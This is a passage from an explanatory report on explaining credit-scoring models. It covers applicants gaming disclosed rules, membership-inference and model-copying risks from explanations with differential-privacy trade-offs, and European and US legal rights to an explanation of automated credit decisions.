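The other factor is the largest number of different true profiles that people can make look the same. If "no card debt, three years in the job" can be an honest description or a disguise for any of four other profiles, the factor is at least 5. When the rule is public, someone with no chance of approval has no reason to disguise herself, so the bank sees her true profile. When the rule is hidden, she may disguise herself in the mistaken hope of a loan. If she would have defaulted, the bank can't tell which of the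 five profiles to be wary of.

Shao and colleagues prove that neither factor can always be avoided. They also describe a method that keeps the increase to roughly the product of the two. These bounds describe worst cases, and the proofs assume that some rule would classify everybody correctly if the bank disclosed it. A real lender might do far better than either bound, so the result undermines the argument that secrecy is the safe choice but doesn't predict how much worse a lender would do by keeping its rule secret.

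### When the firm gains from disclosure

In the models so far, every change an applicant makes is a deception. Wang and colleagues allow some changes to be useful. In their model, a firm offers jobs at a fixed wage to applicants with high or low talent. The firm considers a causal feature, such as education, which makes people more productive, and a correlational feature, which anyone who knows what it is can fake with almost no effort. Talented applicants find it easier to improve the causal feature.

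While the algorithm is secret, the correlational feature helps talented applicants stand out, so they put less effort into education. When the firm discloses the algorithm, everyone fakes that feature and it becomes useless. Talented applicants then have to distinguish themselves by education, which is what benefits the firm. The outcome depends on how much education costs and how much less it costs talented applicants.

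| Cost of improving the causal feature | Response to disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High, but much lower for talented applicants | Only talented applicants invest | The firm gains because it hires only them, but they are worse off because of what they spent |
| Moderate, and only slightly lower for talented applicants | Both groups invest, and the firm hires both | Applicants gain, and so does the firm if the feature raises productivity enough |

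The second row shows that both sides can benefit, but Wang and colleagues found that the firm and the applicants usually have opposite preferences about disclosure. They also found that a firm may have more reason to disclose when the correlational feature predicts well, because that is when secrecy gives talented applicants the least reason to improve themselves.

The argument is theoretical and concerns hiring, but it could plausibly apply to the bank too. A careful borrower who gets a loan because she keeps her phone charged has little reason to clear her card debt first. If the bank discloses the phone rule and has to drop it, she may have to clear the debt to get a loan, which makes her a safer customer but costs her money. Whether she is better off depends on how much she saves in interest later.

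### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested how disclosure affects real people's behaviour. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded their phone use, like the apps many Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

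The researchers first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid participants for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. People changed the number of texts they sent much more readily than the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones.

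The researchers then built two kinds of rule for predicting traits such as income and intelligence. The standard rule used the habits that best predicted the trait when nobody had a reason to cheat. The robust rule also accounted for how easily people could change each habit. For income, the standard rule rewarded making calls and receiving texts and penalised sending texts. The robust rule dropped received texts, penalised sent texts much less, and added a penalty for texts in the evening, which were harder to manipulate.

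In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly chose which rule applied and whether participants saw it. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what each change would earn them. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true traits.

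| | Hidden rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The lender's error would rise by only 9.3% if it switched to the robust rule, which accounts for gaming, when it disclosed.

The robust rule still did better hidden than disclosed, so the price of opacity here was negative, contrary to what Ghalme and colleagues found in their simulations. This is probably because hiding the rule made it harder to game. When participants didn't know the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. Secrecy may work less well for a real lender, because applicants have years to compare notes, whereas each challenge in the experiment lasted a week and nobody got a hidden challenge about a trait after seeing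 the formula for it.

The experiment also tested only the kind of disclosure that the bank has most reason to fear. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so every response to the rule was an attempt to game it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured traits for which the two rules differed clearly, and that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. The 23% may therefore be higher than for a typical rule. But participants could earn at most about ten dollars a week, and people might try harder for a large loan.

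Many lenders rely on keeping the rule secret and regularly retraining the model as people's behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this using the habits they had measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, retraining did almost as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse again. In another simulation, designed to show how much harm gaming can do, the retrained model was still alternating between two bad rules after a thousand rounds. When people faked a feature, the next rule dropped it. They then stopped faking it, so the following rule used it again.

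### Gaming by people other than applicants

Governments in poorer countries often can't observe incomes, so they use things they can see, such as a household's possessions, to decide who gets benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two field studies of how people respond.

In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that after the government disclosed its eligibility formula to local officials, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets and of families borrowing and lending children. The officials handled many cases, so they could use the formula repeatedly. At the bank, the corresponding risk would be a loan officer or broker who knows the rule and coaches customers, and withholding the rule from applicants would not prevent that.

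In Indonesia, Banerjee and others studied a census used to assess household poverty. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Nobody had published a formula, but people could infer from the question what the government cared about. Loan applicants can likewise infer from an application form what the lender cares about. The study's title, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, suggests that the wider effects were small.

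### Which rules a bank can publish

The bank can judge the risk of gaming one feature at a time. It has little to fear from publishing the short rule list from the first section, which uses only missed payments and the size of the loan relative to income. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, and if the bank gets its information from other lenders, she can't hide it either. Knowing the rule gives her a reason to pay on time next year. She can satisfy the rule about loan size by asking for less, which makes her more likely to repay. She could also overstate her income, but the bank can prevent that by checking her payslips.

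A bank would risk much more by publishing a model that relies on battery levels and text messages. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the better predictors of income or intelligence, and it was easy to change. If a bank says it can't explain its model because people would game it, a supervisor might ask which features they would game. People can easily change those features without becoming safer borrowers, and the model's accuracy depends on nobody finding out about them.

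Gaming does the most damage when some people are much better at it than others. If everyone could inflate a score by the same amount, the bank could raise its cut-off by that amount and still pick the same people. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of ability to change their habits found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th percentile. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average.

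These differences can hurt honest applicants even when the bank publishes everything. In the savings example, the bank set its cut-off at seven months because people could borrow two months' worth of savings from relatives. Someone with six months of savings and nobody to borrow from would repay the loan, but the bank turns her down even though she knows the rule.

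## What explanations reveal about training data and the model

A bank can publish a rule that nobody can game and still reveal information it meant to keep private. Its lending model was trained on past customers' records, so an explanation of one applicant's score can also reveal information about those customers. They get nothing in return, because the explanation goes to the applicant. The developers also worry that a rival could collect explanations and use them to build a copy of the model.

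### Explanations made of real records

Some methods explain a decision by showing the past cases that influenced it most. In a version Koh and Liang proposed in 2017, a past borrower's influence is the change in the model's error on the current loan application when developers leave that borrower out of the training data. A refused applicant might see the records of five earlier borrowers and might recognise one of them.

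Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how easily an outsider could exploit this. Someone who has a woman's details can submit them as a new application. If her record comes back among the five examples, he can be certain that it helped train the model. This worked for 63% of the training records in a model built on data from diabetic patients, 24% in one built on photographs of dogs and fish, and 21% in one built on US census data. Each model learned from only about 2,000 records, and the share falls slowly as the dataset grows.

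Small groups were often more exposed. The attack worked for every child under ten in the patient data, although each training set had only about four of them. In the census data, it worked for 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people, but only 16% of Black people and 1% of people under twenty. The model was predicting who earned more than $50,000, and almost nobody under twenty did, so it could classify young people correctly without relying on any one of them. People are most at risk when a model can't easily predict their outcomes from those of similar people.

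Other kinds of explanation can contain real records too. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies of these risks and defences, describes counterfactual tools that pick a real past customer as the example of someone who got a loan. A tool can instead describe a range that covers at least *k* customers, but one study found that this protects people only where the data contain many similar records. Inventing a customer is safer, but it takes longer to compute and the example may be less plausible.

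Interpretable models have the same weakness. If only one past customer fits a branch of a decision tree, anyone who reads the tree and knows her details can see how her loan turned out. In one study that Allana and colleagues review, attackers had more success against decision trees than against black-box models. A bank can reduce the risk by keeping its trees shallow and requiring every branch to cover a minimum number of people.

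### Working out who was in the data

Most explanations contain no training records, but they can still help with *membership inference*, which means trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a bank trained a model on customers who had rescheduled their debts, an employer who found out that an employee was in the data would know she had been in financial trouble.

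The attack works because an explanation carries information about how close a case is to the *decision boundary*, the line between approval and refusal. Training reduces the model's errors on the records it learns from, which tends to push the boundary away from them. A person whose record wasn't used in training is more likely to be near the boundary.

A *gradient* explanation shows this most directly. It reports how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose the model adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into a score *s* between 0 and 1 with the usual S-shaped curve. The gradient for an input with weight *w* is then

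*w* × *s* × (1 − *s*).

At the bank's cut-off of 0.5, *s* × (1 − *s*) is 0.25. For someone who scores 0.02 it is about 0.02, so every bar on her chart is about 13 times shorter. An attacker who submits a person's details and gets back very short bars has some reason to think that the model learned from her. Shokri and colleagues turned this into a simple test, which counts someone as a member if the attributions *φ* vary little around their average:

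Σ(*φ*ᵢ − average *φ*)² ≤ *τ*.

The attacker chooses the threshold *τ* by training *shadow models* on similar data of his own and finding the value that best separates the records they were trained on from other records.

A counterfactual reveals the same kind of information, because it shows how far the applicant is from the decision boundary. Allana and colleagues cite an attack by Pawelczyk and others that uses this distance to identify people whose data was in the training set.

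### When the attack works

Shokri and colleagues tried the attack on six datasets. Half of the records they tested were from the model's training data, so an attacker who guessed would be right half the time.

| Data | Inputs | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
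| Photographs, 100 categories | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack succeeded when the model had many inputs and had memorised its training records, doing much better on them than on new ones. The image models had also memorised their training records, but their gradients varied so much from one picture to the next that the attack couldn't identify which pictures had been used in training. In experiments with artificial data, gradients revealed almost nothing about whether a record had been used in training when there were fewer than about 100 inputs. A bank that scores people from a 20-question form is therefore less vulnerable to this attack than a lender that uses thousands of facts from applicants' phones.

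Shokri and colleagues also tested LIME and SmoothGrad, two perturbation methods, which probe the model with altered versions of an application. Attacks on them did no better than guessing. The evidence for LIME was weak because the test was small and the gradient attack also failed on one of the test's two datasets.

These methods may have gained their apparent safety by explaining the model less well. The altered applications can be unlike any real person's, so they show how the model behaves on inputs it learned nothing about. If a model has memorised a customer's record, a faithful explanation of her score ought to reflect that. Shokri and colleagues suggest that these methods' failure to reveal whether a record was in the training data could count as a serious flaw.

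### Stronger attacks

An attack that is right only 55% of the time could still identify a few people with near certainty. Later studies therefore measure the share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly naming only one non-member in 1,000. Random guessing at that error rate would identify 0.1% of members.

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, used this measure on large image models that they had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of pictures. For each picture, the attacker trains some shadow models with it and some without it, adds up the sizes of the attributions in each case, and checks which group the real model resembles. With plain gradients, the attack identified 9.3% of members in one set of photographs and 21% in a set of food pictures. With a gradient-based version of SHAP, it identified 0.6% in both.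 A strong attack that used the model's error on each picture, and no explanation, identified 5.4% in the first set, fewer than the attack with plain gradients, so explanations can reveal more than the model's predictions do.

The newest of these studies, *DeepLeak*, makes the perturbation methods look less safe. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 explanation methods on three image datasets and then tried to reduce the leaks. The table shows the percentage of members the attack identified for five of the methods, before and after the defences.

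| Method | Photographs, before | Photographs, after | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 18.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients averaged along a path) | 16.4 | 4.0 | 43.5 | 15.9 |
| SHAP | 11.8 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 0.3 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 1.1 | 21.5 | 0.1 |
| Anchors (if-then rules that keep the decision the same) | 43.3 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 |

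Anchors, which relies on perturbation as SHAP and LIME do, leaked more than any of the other 14 methods on two of the three datasets. Shokri and colleagues had used an attack too weak to detect such leakage, and had conjectured that perturbation methods were not vulnerable.

The high figures come from something close to a worst case. The attacker already held part of the training data, and the researchers reported the best of 20 runs. A standard attack, in which the shadow models' members and non-members came from the same source, identified at most 0.52% of members on one photograph dataset. None of the data resembled a loan application.

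For methods with adjustable settings, the defence searches for settings that leak less. For the others, it caps the largest attributions, sets the smallest to zero and adds random noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the defence reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% overall, and by more for some methods, while usefulness fell by about 3.3% on average.

The loss of usefulness may be greater than the reported 3.3%. That figure is based on how little an explanation changes when its input changes slightly, so a blank chart, which never changes, would get a perfect score. Noise often improved the score. Nobody checked whether people could still learn anything from the altered explanations. The defences also come with no guarantee, so a stronger attack could undo some of the gain.

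### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what the bank releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them leaves out one person. A procedure M, such as a method for producing explanations, is differentially private if for every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

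The procedure has to include some randomness, so that either dataset could have produced the same output. A smaller value of ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000 or less. Ignoring δ, we can calculate from the formula what a given ε guarantees.

| ε | How much likelier one person's presence can make an output | How sure an attacker who starts at 50% can become | Most members he can identify with one false alarm per 1,000 |
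|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | No limit |

At ε = 8, differential privacy guarantees very little, but it can still protect data well in practice. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their image models with differential privacy and repeated their best attack. It had slight success on one dataset at ε = 8 and did no better than guessing at most of the stricter settings. These results cover only the attacks they tried, whereas the formal guarantee covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

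The bank can add the randomness while it trains the model. Any explanation it computes from the model alone then has the same protection, and the bank can give out as many as it likes. But some methods also use real records to produce an explanation, and those records need separate protection. SHAP, for example, uses them when it compares an applicant with a reference group.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed a method for this. Like LIME, it looks for a simple set of weights *φ* that imitates the model near the applicant *z*. It does so by minimising

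(1/*m*) Σ α(‖*x* − *z*‖) × (*φ* · (*x* − *z*) − *f*(*x*))²,

where *x* runs over *m* real records, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for each, and α gives more weight to records that resemble the applicant's. The method improves the weights in small steps and adds random noise at every step, so that no single record can noticeably affect the result.

Each explanation weakens the privacy protection. If the bank gives 100 explanations at ε = 0.1 each, the simplest calculation gives a total of ε = 10, although tighter calculations can give a lower figure. Patel and colleagues use less of the privacy allowance by reusing earlier explanations for similar applicants. Their method used most of its allowance on roughly the first 100 of 1,500 requests. Once the allowance is gone, the method can still build new explanations from old ones without further privacy loss, but these are less accurate.

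### What the noise costs

Patel and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that privacy adds to an explanation. Leaving out slowly changing factors, it grows in proportion to

√*n* / (*m* × ε),

where *n* is the number of inputs. With twice as many records, a bank can halve ε for about the same limit on the error. In their experiments, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 made the error about six times larger for film reviews and 22 times larger for a census dataset. At ε = 0.1 the private explanations of the reviews still agreed with LIME on 3.9 of the five most influential words, on average. But the census dataset had 1.5 million records and the reviews numbered nearly nine million. A small lender would have to accept worse explanations or weaker protection.

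Training the model privately can reduce accuracy more. A network that judged whether film reviews were positive was right 83.6% of the time without privacy, 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5, which is barely better than chance. When Patel and colleagues explained a model of facial expressions trained with similarly strict privacy, the pixels marked as important appeared to be scattered at random. The explanation may well have been accurate, since the model had learned almost nothing.

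Huang and colleagues report much less damage, with accuracy remaining high after private fine-tuning. Their models had already learned a lot from other pictures, so they probably needed to learn less from the private ones. Huang and colleagues did not study how private fine-tuning affected the quality of the explanations. Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained image models privately, at ε between 8 and 10, and the models lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance.

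### Why small groups lose more

The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, and it is the same size however many people share her characteristics. Suppose the bank wants to publish how many people in each group repaid, with ε = 0.1. A standard method adds noise that changes each count by 10 people on average. That changes the repayment rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but by 20 points in a group of 50. Similarly, a model trained with noise can still learn a pattern that thousands of people share, but may lose one that only 50 do.

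The evidence on explanations fits this, but it is indirect. Patel and colleagues found that their method used more of its privacy budget where similar records were scarce and where a model had memorised its data. They note that such regions often correspond to underrepresented groups, but they didn't compare the explanations that different groups received. They also cite Bagdasaryan and others, who concluded that differential privacy affects accuracy unequally across groups.

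The bank can't exempt small groups from the noise, because their records are often the easiest to expose. An applicant from a small group may have to choose between a worse explanation and a greater risk of exposing the records of people like her. Collecting more records from such groups would ease the conflict, but the bank would have to ask more people in them for their data.

### Copying the model

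A rival who wants to copy the bank's model can submit applications and train its own model on the answers. Explanations reduce the number of applications it needs. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant. Each score gives the rival one equation, so it needs 21 scores to work out the 20 weights and the constant. If the bank provides a gradient explanation, the rival needs only one application, because the explanation lists all 20 weights and the score that comes with it gives the constant.

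Most models are harder to copy than this, and explanations seldom reduce the number of queries so neatly. Milli and others showed in 2019 that copying a model took fewer queries with gradient explanations than with predictions alone. Allana and colleagues describe later attacks that reduced the number further or did not need access to the predictions. Some of these attacks need no real data, because the copier can generate artificial inputs. Reducing the number of queries matters most when the model's owner charges for each one.

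Counterfactuals help a rival copy a model because they lie just across its decision boundary. If a bank lends up to some limit between zero and 10,000 euros, a rival who sees only approvals and refusals needs about ten well-chosen applications to find the limit to the nearest 10 euros. A single counterfactual about the size of the loan can reveal it. Aïvodji and others copied models accurately from a small number of counterfactuals. Wang and others then asked for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave them pairs of points on either side of the boundary and further reduced the number of queries.

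Explanations with the qualities that applicants want can be the most useful to a rival trying to copy the model. For example, a set of varied counterfactuals shows the rival several parts of the model's decision boundary at once.

Differential privacy does little to prevent copying. It hides what the model learned from any one customer but is meant to preserve the general patterns, which are what a rival wants. The bank could limit how many explanations each person gets, since copying the model takes many more than the one an applicant needs. That would slow a rival down, but it might not stop one as determined as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards.

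Withholding explanations would not stop copying either, because anyone who can use a model can learn to imitate it from its answers. Similarly, rivals can learn to imitate a language model even if the company that owns it hides its written reasoning. A copy can also harm customers, because an attacker can use it to study the people in the original training data without sending the bank any more queries.

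### Whether a useful explanation has to leak

Patel and colleagues "strongly suspect" that explanations inevitably leak private information and must lose some quality before anyone can release them safely. Nobody has proved a lower bound on this loss that would be comparable to the fairness impossibility results.

A weaker version of the claim does follow from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose an explanation reveals nothing about any individual, so that ε and δ are both zero. Removing one customer from the data then leaves the chance of every possible explanation unchanged, and so does removing the rest one by one. The bank would be just as likely to give the same explanation if it had no data, so the explanation can't describe anything the model learned from its customers.

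The leak can be very small, though. At ε = 0.01, one customer's record can make an explanation at most 1% more likely. A pattern shared by 1,000 customers can make it up to 22,000 times more likely, because the effects multiply. An applicant can therefore learn a lot from an explanation about how the bank treats people with card debt, while learning almost nothing about any one of them.

There are exceptions at both extremes. If the bank's managers wrote the lending rule without looking at customer records, the bank can explain it completely without exposing any customer's data. Patel and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a model whose every decision depends on whether one person was in the data. Any honest explanation of that model would reveal whether she was in it, but so would the decisions alone.

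### Which explanation to give to whom

Allana and colleagues propose showing each person only as much of an explanation as she needs, using a bank's online loan system as an example. Together with the evidence on attacks, this suggests how a bank could limit what its explanations reveal about the training data and the model.

| Who gets it | What costs little | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | One counterfactual about her own application, with rounded amounts | Records of real customers; many varied counterfactuals |
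| Loan officer | The main reasons for the score | Sensitive details she doesn't need, or facts that give them away |
| Developer | Any type, including gradients, for invented applicants | Explanations of real customers' decisions |
| Supervisor | Error rates for large groups; permission to test the model | Publishing exact figures for very small groups |

The loan officer's row is harder to apply than it looks. If a chart hides the applicant's age but shows that she has had credit for 30 years, the officer can guess her age. Removing both details might also remove the reason for the refusal. Allana and colleagues suggest letting the applicant agree to share the details when she wants to discuss the decision.

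A refused applicant loses little under this arrangement, since she can still learn what to change from one rounded counterfactual. The conflict is sharper for a supervisor who suspects that the bank mistreats a small minority. If the group has 50 members, noise that moves its repayment rate by 20 percentage points could hide discrimination or create the appearance of it. The supervisor would need the exact figures, which the bank could provide in confidence, but the group's members would have to rely on the supervisor's account of them.

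## Commercial secrecy and the legal right to an explanation

A bank may be willing to show its model to a regulator but not to the public. Rivals could copy the model and loan applicants could game it, so the bank will want to treat it as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. But an applicant who is refused needs to know enough to challenge the refusal. Courts and legislators have tried to reconcile these demands by letting different people see different amounts of information.

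### A refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, her credit score was actually good.

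CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had broken this rule, at least by failing to explain properly why it couldn't give her the information. But the court that had to enforce the decision wasn't sure what the agency should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

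The Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on 27 February 2025. According to the official summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company has to tell the person which of her data it used in the decision and how, by explaining the "procedure and principles actually applied" in terms she can understand. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a company could instead tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

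The bank could do much of this in a paragraph. It could list the facts it used about the applicant, say that her short employment history and the size of the loan raised her score the most, and add that it would have lent her 4,000 euros instead of 6,000. She would probably learn less from the algorithm. If the model adds up the outputs of 300 decision trees, she could follow her data through every tree, but she would get 300 small numbers and little idea of which facts mattered.

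Some national courts had required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes cases in which people demanded source code or exact scoring formulas. The courts generally held that companies did not have to reveal enough for people to recalculate their scores. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the average weight a system gave each factor across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such averages can mislead an individual. Górski points out that a model may give income half the weight in general but refuse one person because of her credit history. Average weights alone would not have told CK how the agency had used her data.

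These GDPR rules cover decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank might argue that they don't apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The Court made that argument harder to sustain in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. It held that an agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An officer who normally refuses anyone above 0.5 is drawing strongly on the score, although the bank could object that the score comes from its own model, not an agency's.

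### Who weighs the secret

If a company considers part of an explanation to be a trade secret, the Court requires it to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the records of past borrowers that some explanation methods display.

Section 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies as the provision at issue, generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, so legislators can't settle the conflict in advance in the company's favour. Less than two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers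 about the ruling.

Suppose an applicant asks the bank for the data it used about her, the exact weight of every input and the scores of 50 similar applicants. An authority would have little reason to let the bank withhold her own data, since she needs it to check for mistakes. The exact weights could help a rival and might add little to a clear statement of the main reasons. The other applicants' scores would help her check whether the bank treats similar people alike, but they are other people's data. The authority could make that comparison itself, or give her the scores without names if nobody could identify the applicants from them. The Court's summary doesn't rank these interests, so authorities in two countries could reach different decisions on the same facts.

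American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In a 2016 case about the COMPAS risk scores, Wisconsin's highest court allowed their use even though the formula was proprietary. Górski explains that the courts accepted this because the judge had separate reasons for the decision.

The European procedure gives applicants more, but they may have to wait years for it. CK's case concerned a contract worth 120 euros a year. The court in Vienna referred the case in February 2022 and received an answer three years later.

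### Article 86 and the consumer credit rules

Two newer European laws also contain a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

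Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Górski concludes that for credit scoring, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. The directive's rules took effect on 20 November 2026 and require a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. A bank therefore can't avoid the duty by having an officer make the final decision. Article 86 could still matter to a self-employed plumber who wants a loan for her business, because the directive protects only consumers.

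The date when people can start using Article 86 is less certain. The AI Act originally set it at 2 August 2026 (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and Euronews reported that the delay would cover systems that assess loan applications (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The EU adopted an amended version in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

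That regulation doesn't change the wording of Article 86. For systems like the bank's, it postpones only the rules in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date, so Article 86 formally already applies.

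In practice, Article 86 seems to bind hardly anyone yet. The 2026 regulation also rewrote Article 111, which now exempts operators of high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027, including every system in use today, unless their designs change significantly on or after that date. On a literal reading, the bank would owe no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigned its model or introduced a new one after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

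The exemption could last a long time. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A lender that buys an established scoring product in 2029 might therefore be exempt. Lenders that retrain their models every few months will want to know whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

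The AI Act also requires deployers who use a high-risk system to make decisions about people to tell those people so. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that this duty has a grace period as well. Until the duty applies, some people won't know there is a system to ask about.

The 2026 regulation doesn't amend the GDPR, so it leaves the right CK relied on intact. The Commission proposed its changes to the GDPR in a separate bill. The regulation adds a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank could rely on this provision to compare error rates between ethnic groups, although Cuatrecasas points out that it doesn't require anyone to check for bias.

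### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law contains no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes the standard, which requires the reasons to be specific, to include the principal ones, and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

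The Bureau once gave lenders firm guidance on what this means for AI. It said in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex. A year later it considered the case of a lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. The law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) that "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason. The lender would have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought.

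The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law, confirms that the statutory duty remains. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the Bureau issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, which again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning. A Colorado law will go further from 1 January 2027, requiring explanations of consequential automated decisions.

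| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision is automated, or the lender draws strongly on an agency's automated score | Which of her data the company used, and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing of personal data plays a part in assessing a consumer | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A listed high-risk system contributed to a decision with serious effects, and no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
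| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or takes a similar step | The specific principal reasons |

The American and European rules can give the same applicant different information. An American lender could accurately tell the applicant who scored 0.62 that its principal reasons were her short employment history and the size of the loan, without mentioning that her age had also counted against her. Under the European ruling, she is entitled to know which data the bank used, so the bank would have to mention her age. The American notice is short, though, and applicants can get it without anyone first weighing the bank's interest in secrecy.

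### Confidential access for experts

A bank's supervisor has no reason to game or copy its model, so the bank can safely show the supervisor much more than it shows applicants, provided the supervisor keeps it confidential. The bank can therefore give applicants short reasons, give the supervisor the full technical documents, and let outside auditors test the model under an agreement not to reveal how it works.

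Parts of this arrangement already exist. Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, see a system's source code. The 2026 regulation strengthened the position of public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce bans on discrimination. These bodies can get documents from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the developer or deployer if necessary. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

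The 2026 regulation also lets a company under investigation by the EU's AI Office see the Office's file on terms that protect business secrets. The two sides negotiate these terms, and the Office sets them if they can't agree. A court could use a similar procedure to let an applicant's expert examine the bank's model without telling the applicant the details.

Giving experts access to the model has a big advantage over sending everyone longer explanations, because an auditor can test it with invented applicants and find discrimination that the bank's own account leaves out. She can also check the short reasons applicants receive. If the bank says employment history was decisive, she can change it and see whether the decision changes.

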